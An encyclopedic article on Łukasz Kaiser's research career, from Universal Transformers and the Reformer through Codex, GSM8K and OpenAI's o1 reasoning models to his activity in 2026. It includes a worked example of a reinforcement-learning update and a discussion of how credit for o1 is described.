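A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same number of processing steps on an easy input as on a hard one of the same length. It also did poorly on some simple tasks, such as copying strings longer than those in its training data. *Universal Transformers* (2018), which Kaiser wrote with Mostafa Dehghani and others, introduced a model that applies one layer repeatedly and learns when to stop at each position. The Neural GPU had also repeated a single update rule, but it updated each cell from its neighbours instead of using attention. The new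 model beat the standard Transformer by 0.9 BLEU on English-to-German translation.

Kaiser then returned to games, which he had last worked on in 2012 with a program that learned board games from video. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), with Kaiser as first author, used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In an Atari game, the system sees the screen, presses buttons and gets points. It starts by pressing buttons more or less at random, and when a series of moves leads to points, training makes those moves more likely in similar situations.

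This takes a great deal of play. Researchers often gave their systems 200 million frames of a game, or more than five weeks of continuous play. Kaiser and his colleagues allowed only 100,000 interactions, about two hours. Their system used this experience to train a second network to predict the next screen and the reward for any button press, then practised mostly on those predictions. It alternated between training the predictor and practising, because better play reached parts of the game that the predictor had not yet seen. Given the same amount of play, it did better in most of the games tested than the leading methods that had no such predictor. Its final scores were generally lower than those of systems that had played for weeks.

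*Reformer* (2020), by Nikita Kitaev, Kaiser and Anselm Levskaya, reduced the computation that attention needs on long texts. Softmax gives most of the weight to the few keys that match a query best, so comparing the query with all the others is largely wasted work. The Reformer sorts similar vectors into groups and compares only vectors within a group. For a text of n tokens, the computation grows with n log n instead of n². The network also saves memory by recalculating its layers' intermediate results during training instead of storing them all. The grouping can miss a good match, so the Reformer repeats it several times with different random groupings, which makes it more accurate but slower.

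The team published the Reformer's code in Trax, a newer deep learning library that Kaiser helped write. He left Google for OpenAI in 2021.

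## OpenAI, reasoning models and his present position, 2021 to 2026

Kaiser was at OpenAI by July 2021, when the company published a paper on Codex, a language model trained on public computer code. He was one of the paper's many authors. They tested Codex on 164 small programming tasks, each with a description in English and automatic tests for the finished program. GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time, solved none of them. Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt. With 100 attempts per task, at least one passed the tests for 70.2% of them.

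The second paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Karl Cobbe, Kaiser and ten others, followed in October 2021. It introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school math problems. In his 2025 talk, Kaiser gave an example of their difficulty: Tom has eight balls and sells three, so how many does he have left? Models at the time got about 35% right. Larger models did better, but on the existing trend a score of 60% would have required hundreds of trillions of parameters (weights). GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the internet did not hold enough text to train a model that much larger. Kaiser said the amount of training data has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, although researchers had once hoped that bigger models would need less.

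In the 2021 paper, Cobbe, Kaiser and the others improved results without enlarging the model. They trained a second network, the verifier, on solutions labelled by whether they reached the right number. The main model then wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the verifier picked one. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 175 billion that had a single attempt.

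OpenAI credited Kaiser as the long-context lead for GPT-4, released in March 2023, with Gabriel Goh and Clemens Winter as co-leads. The larger version of GPT-4 had a context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, of about 32,000 tokens, compared with GPT-3's 2,048. Kaiser had worked on the same problem at Google with the Reformer, though OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4 handles long texts.

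### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Kaiser said the work had taken a few years. A reasoning model is usually an ordinary Transformer that writes some text for itself, called a chain of thought, before it answers. For a word problem, this text might contain the intermediate sums.

Ordinary training cannot teach a model to write a good chain of thought. It relies on calculating how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error, which is not possible when the model chooses between separate words with nothing halfway between them. OpenAI therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a pre-trained model attempts a problem many times, a checker compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely.

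OpenAI has not published its exact method, but a textbook version shows the idea. A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9. How many rolls are left? Suppose the model starts with "4 × 6 = 24" a quarter of the time and goes on to the correct answer, 15. Otherwise it starts with "4 + 6 = 10" and gets 1. Suppose also that a single adjustable number z sets the probability p of the correct start, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). After a batch of attempts, the update is

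new z = z + s × average of (r − r̄) × g

where s is the step size, r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ is the average reward in the batch. The last factor, g, is the rate at which the logarithm of the attempt's probability rises with z. It is 1 − p for the correct start and −p for the wrong one.

| Attempt | r − r̄ | g | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6, correct | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
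| 4 + 6, wrong | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 4 + 6, wrong | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 4 + 6, wrong | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.0625 |

The products average 0.1875. With a step size of 4, z rises by 0.75, and the probability of the correct start goes from 25% to 41%. Two more typical rounds raise it to 65% and then 82%. The model learns only from which of its own attempts ended in the right number, without seeing any worked solutions.

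If the model never found the right answer, every reward would be 0 and z would not change. This is why reasoning models start from a pre-trained model such as GPT-4, which already solves some problems. A weakness of the method is that the checker tests only the final answer, so a chain with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one.

The chain can also include actions, such as a web search. Kaiser's example was the question of when the San Francisco zoo opens today. An older model would have to rely on opening hours memorised in training, which may have changed since. A reasoning model can learn from a few examples to look up the zoo's website, and the same strategy then works for any zoo.

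### What the test scores measure

Kaiser's main evidence came from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. It has 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes answers easy to check. He said that GPT-4 scored about 13%, o1-preview 56% and o1 83%, and that by October 2025 the best models were above 90%. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1 shows that the 83% came from taking the most common answer among 64 attempts. With one attempt per question, o1 averaged 74%.

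He argued that these results showed learning from less data. Pre-training on most of the internet had produced a score of 13%, and reinforcement learning on a much smaller number of mathematics and coding problems raised it above 80%. However, the reinforcement learning built on the pre-training. The model also attempts each problem many times in training and writes at length when tested. The scores therefore show that a pre-trained model can gain a lot from relatively few new problems by using a lot of computation, but not that a machine can learn mathematics from as little material as a student does.

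Kaiser also co-authored *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which OpenAI published in February 2025. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1 reached a rating of 1673, better than 89% of the human competitors. The team then gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and a hand-designed procedure for choosing which of its many programs to submit. This version competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest's rules and finished in the 49th percentile. A later model, o3, had no such procedure but reached 2724 on Codeforces, in the 99.8th percentile, and scored above the gold-medal threshold on the same Olympiad problems. It had learned some ways of checking its programs on its own, such as writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of the faster one.

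By late 2026, the leading models solve nearly every problem on tests like the AIME, so these tests are no longer much use for judging which model is better.

### Credit for o1

Descriptions of Kaiser's part in this work vary. An older speaker biography published by Ingeniøren, a Danish engineering newspaper, says only that he "recently worked on GPT4 and Codex models". OpenAI's notice for his 2025 talk credits him with "co-developing" reasoning models, while the speaker biography on the event page says he "co-invented" them. Pathway, an AI company with which he has ties, extends "co-invented" to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-5 in *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), a notice for a debate in San Francisco. Some online profiles say he led the development of o1.

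OpenAI's own credits for o1 are more precise. They list seven leaders of the reasoning research: Jakub Pachocki, Jerry Tworek, Liam Fedus, Kaiser, Mark Chen, Szymon Sidor and Wojciech Zaremba. Tworek is marked "overall", so he was the overall lead. A separate group of foundational contributors includes Cobbe, Ilya Sutskever and Noam Brown. "Co-invented" is defensible for reasoning models if it means that Kaiser was one of the seven leaders. It is much too strong for GPT-4, which has hundreds of credited contributors and on which Kaiser's documented role was long context.

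### Kaiser's account of progress

In the 2025 talk, Kaiser said he judges AI research by asking whether machines can learn from less data. He had recently heard a Berkeley professor ask where the self-driving cars were. Kaiser had taken one to the station in San Francisco that day and wanted to laugh, until he realised it could not have driven him over the bridge to Berkeley. A person with as much driving experience in the city could have driven anywhere in California. He thinks the same problem makes it hard to build AI scientists, because research often starts from three or four papers and a few experiments.

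His proposed solution is to use models with more computational power, meaning more memory and more calculation for a given input. Researchers long believed that powerful models could only memorise their training data. Kaiser borrowed Sutskever's picture of two circles that once seemed separate, one containing powerful models and the other containing models that learn well. He described the field's history since recurrent networks (RNNs) as an effort to make the circles overlap. In the table, n is the length of a text and m is its length including the chain of thought.

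| | RNN | Transformer | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | fixed | grows with n | grows with m |
| Computation | grows with n | grows with n² | grows with m² |
| Work done in parallel | little | a lot, in training | little |
| What it can learn from | any text | any text | problems with checkable answers, after pre-training |

He compared the three to snails. The first carries a fixed amount in its stomach, and the second packs every word it meets onto its shell. The third can stop and fill its shell with its own notes before it goes on. A 10,000-token chain of thought on a 100-token question requires about 10,000 times as many comparisons between positions as the question alone. The model sets the length of the chain, so in principle it has no fixed limit on memory. This gives it room for intermediate results, which the finite automata in Kaiser's thesis lacked.

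Kaiser's framework explains why a more powerful model might help, but it cannot predict whether anyone will manage to train it. When an audience member asked about learning, Kaiser acknowledged that there was no good theory of why some models learn well. He said researchers had found the ones that do by trying many tricks, and compared this to building planes without aerodynamics.

Kaiser mentioned safety only in passing during the talk, when he said that self-driving cars have to be safe and that human drivers are reasonably safe too. He did not discuss the risks of AI. OpenAI's summary of the talk nevertheless says that he emphasised safety. Its claim that he wanted progress to be accessible to all has more basis, because he said that university laboratories could contribute to reasoning research without paying for their own pre-training.

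In November 2025, the investor Matt Turck asked Kaiser in an interview whether progress was slowing. Kaiser said it was not. He said that progress looked like a smooth exponential from inside a laboratory, and that reasoning models were still at an early stage.

### Three limits, and one of them in 2026

In the talk, Kaiser named three main weaknesses of reasoning models. They generate one token at a time, so extra chips do little to speed up a single chain of thought. The chain must also fit in the model's context, and longer contexts require more memory and computation. The third weakness, which he thought was the most serious, is that reinforcement learning works only where something can check the answer.

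His example was ChatGPT going to a bar, where it would have to hold a conversation with old friends and people it had just met, or tell a joke that suited the audience. No checker can mark a joke as correct, but a model can still learn from jokes and conversations in pre-training, where it only has to predict the next word. Kaiser hoped that researchers would eventually be able to apply reinforcement learning to all kinds of data, and that the boundary between it and pre-training would become "more of a slider".

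AI progress in mathematics depends heavily on how answers are checked. Eduardo Sontag, a professor at Northeastern University, asked when ChatGPT would work with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Kaiser replied that the model could probably install Lean, but had seen little of it in training and would not be very good at it. He expected this to change within months. He was right, and in 2026 AI systems wrote long proofs that Lean accepted. This was a large advance on matching a whole number from 0 to 999, but a machine can still check the work, so the progress fits his view of where the limit lies.

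The evidence from other fields is less clear. In April 2026, Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, appeared on the podcast Unsupervised Learning in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* and discussed extending reinforcement learning to longer tasks and to subjects where answers are harder to check. The subject came up again as an open problem when Kaiser appeared on the podcast in June, in *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*. The restriction had loosened since Kaiser's talk, but nobody had a general replacement for the checker.

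According to the programme notes for the June episode, he was unsure whether Transformers could generalise as people do. He said that AI had made his own research ten times more productive. He used Codex every day; by then the name referred to OpenAI's coding agent, which writes and runs programs by itself.

### After OpenAI

Kaiser appears to have left OpenAI in the first half of 2026. In December 2025, AI Podcast's *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google* introduced him as "Lead Researcher at OpenAI", although OpenAI itself had called him a research scientist that autumn. By June 2026, Unsupervised Learning was calling him a "former researcher at both Google Brain and OpenAI". His exact departure date is unclear, as are his employer and title in December 2026.

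Tworek had left OpenAI in January 2026. He founded Core Automation, which aims to automate its own research. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company is looking for learning methods beyond pre-training and reinforcement learning, and for designs that scale better than the Transformer.

Some online profiles call Kaiser a co-founder of Pathway, which is also trying to replace the Transformer, but the company's own pages contradict this. Pathway's *Who We Are* names Zuzanna Stamirowska and Jan Chorowski as co-founders and describes Kaiser as a "Business Angel", an individual who invests in young companies. The notice for the San Francisco debate names a third co-founder, Adrian Kosowski. Pathway's *media kit* lists Kaiser among its "investors and advisors". He may have done more than invest, as XYZ's *Pathway wants to rewrite the economics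 of AI* reports that he supported the team behind the company's 2025 paper on Dragon Hatchling, its alternative to the Transformer.

He was nevertheless billed as the Transformer's defender at the May 2026 debate, a light-hearted event staged as a boxing match. Kosowski and Llion Jones, one of Kaiser's co-authors on the Transformer paper, were on the other side.

Jones co-founded Sakana AI, where he is chief technology officer. Aidan Gomez, Kaiser's former intern, co-founded Cohere and runs it. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar co-founded Adept and then Essential AI, Jakob Uszkoreit co-founded the biotechnology company Inceptive, and Illia Polosukhin co-founded NEAR, a blockchain project. Noam Shazeer co-founded Character.AI in 2021. All seven of Kaiser's co-authors have started companies. The claim that he alone of the eight founded no company seems right for his years at OpenAI, but his work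 since then is too poorly documented to say whether it still held in late 2026.

Another claim, that he was the only one of the eight still doing technical work at a large AI laboratory, stopped being true by 2024. Shazeer returned to Google that year as part of a $2.7 billion deal and became a co-lead of its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*.

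The Transformer also earned Kaiser the NEC C&C Prize, a Japanese award for work on computers and communications. In October 2024, the University of Wrocław congratulated him on the prize and cited the 2017 paper as his best-known work. In June 2026, Shazeer announced that he was moving to OpenAI to lead research on model architectures.
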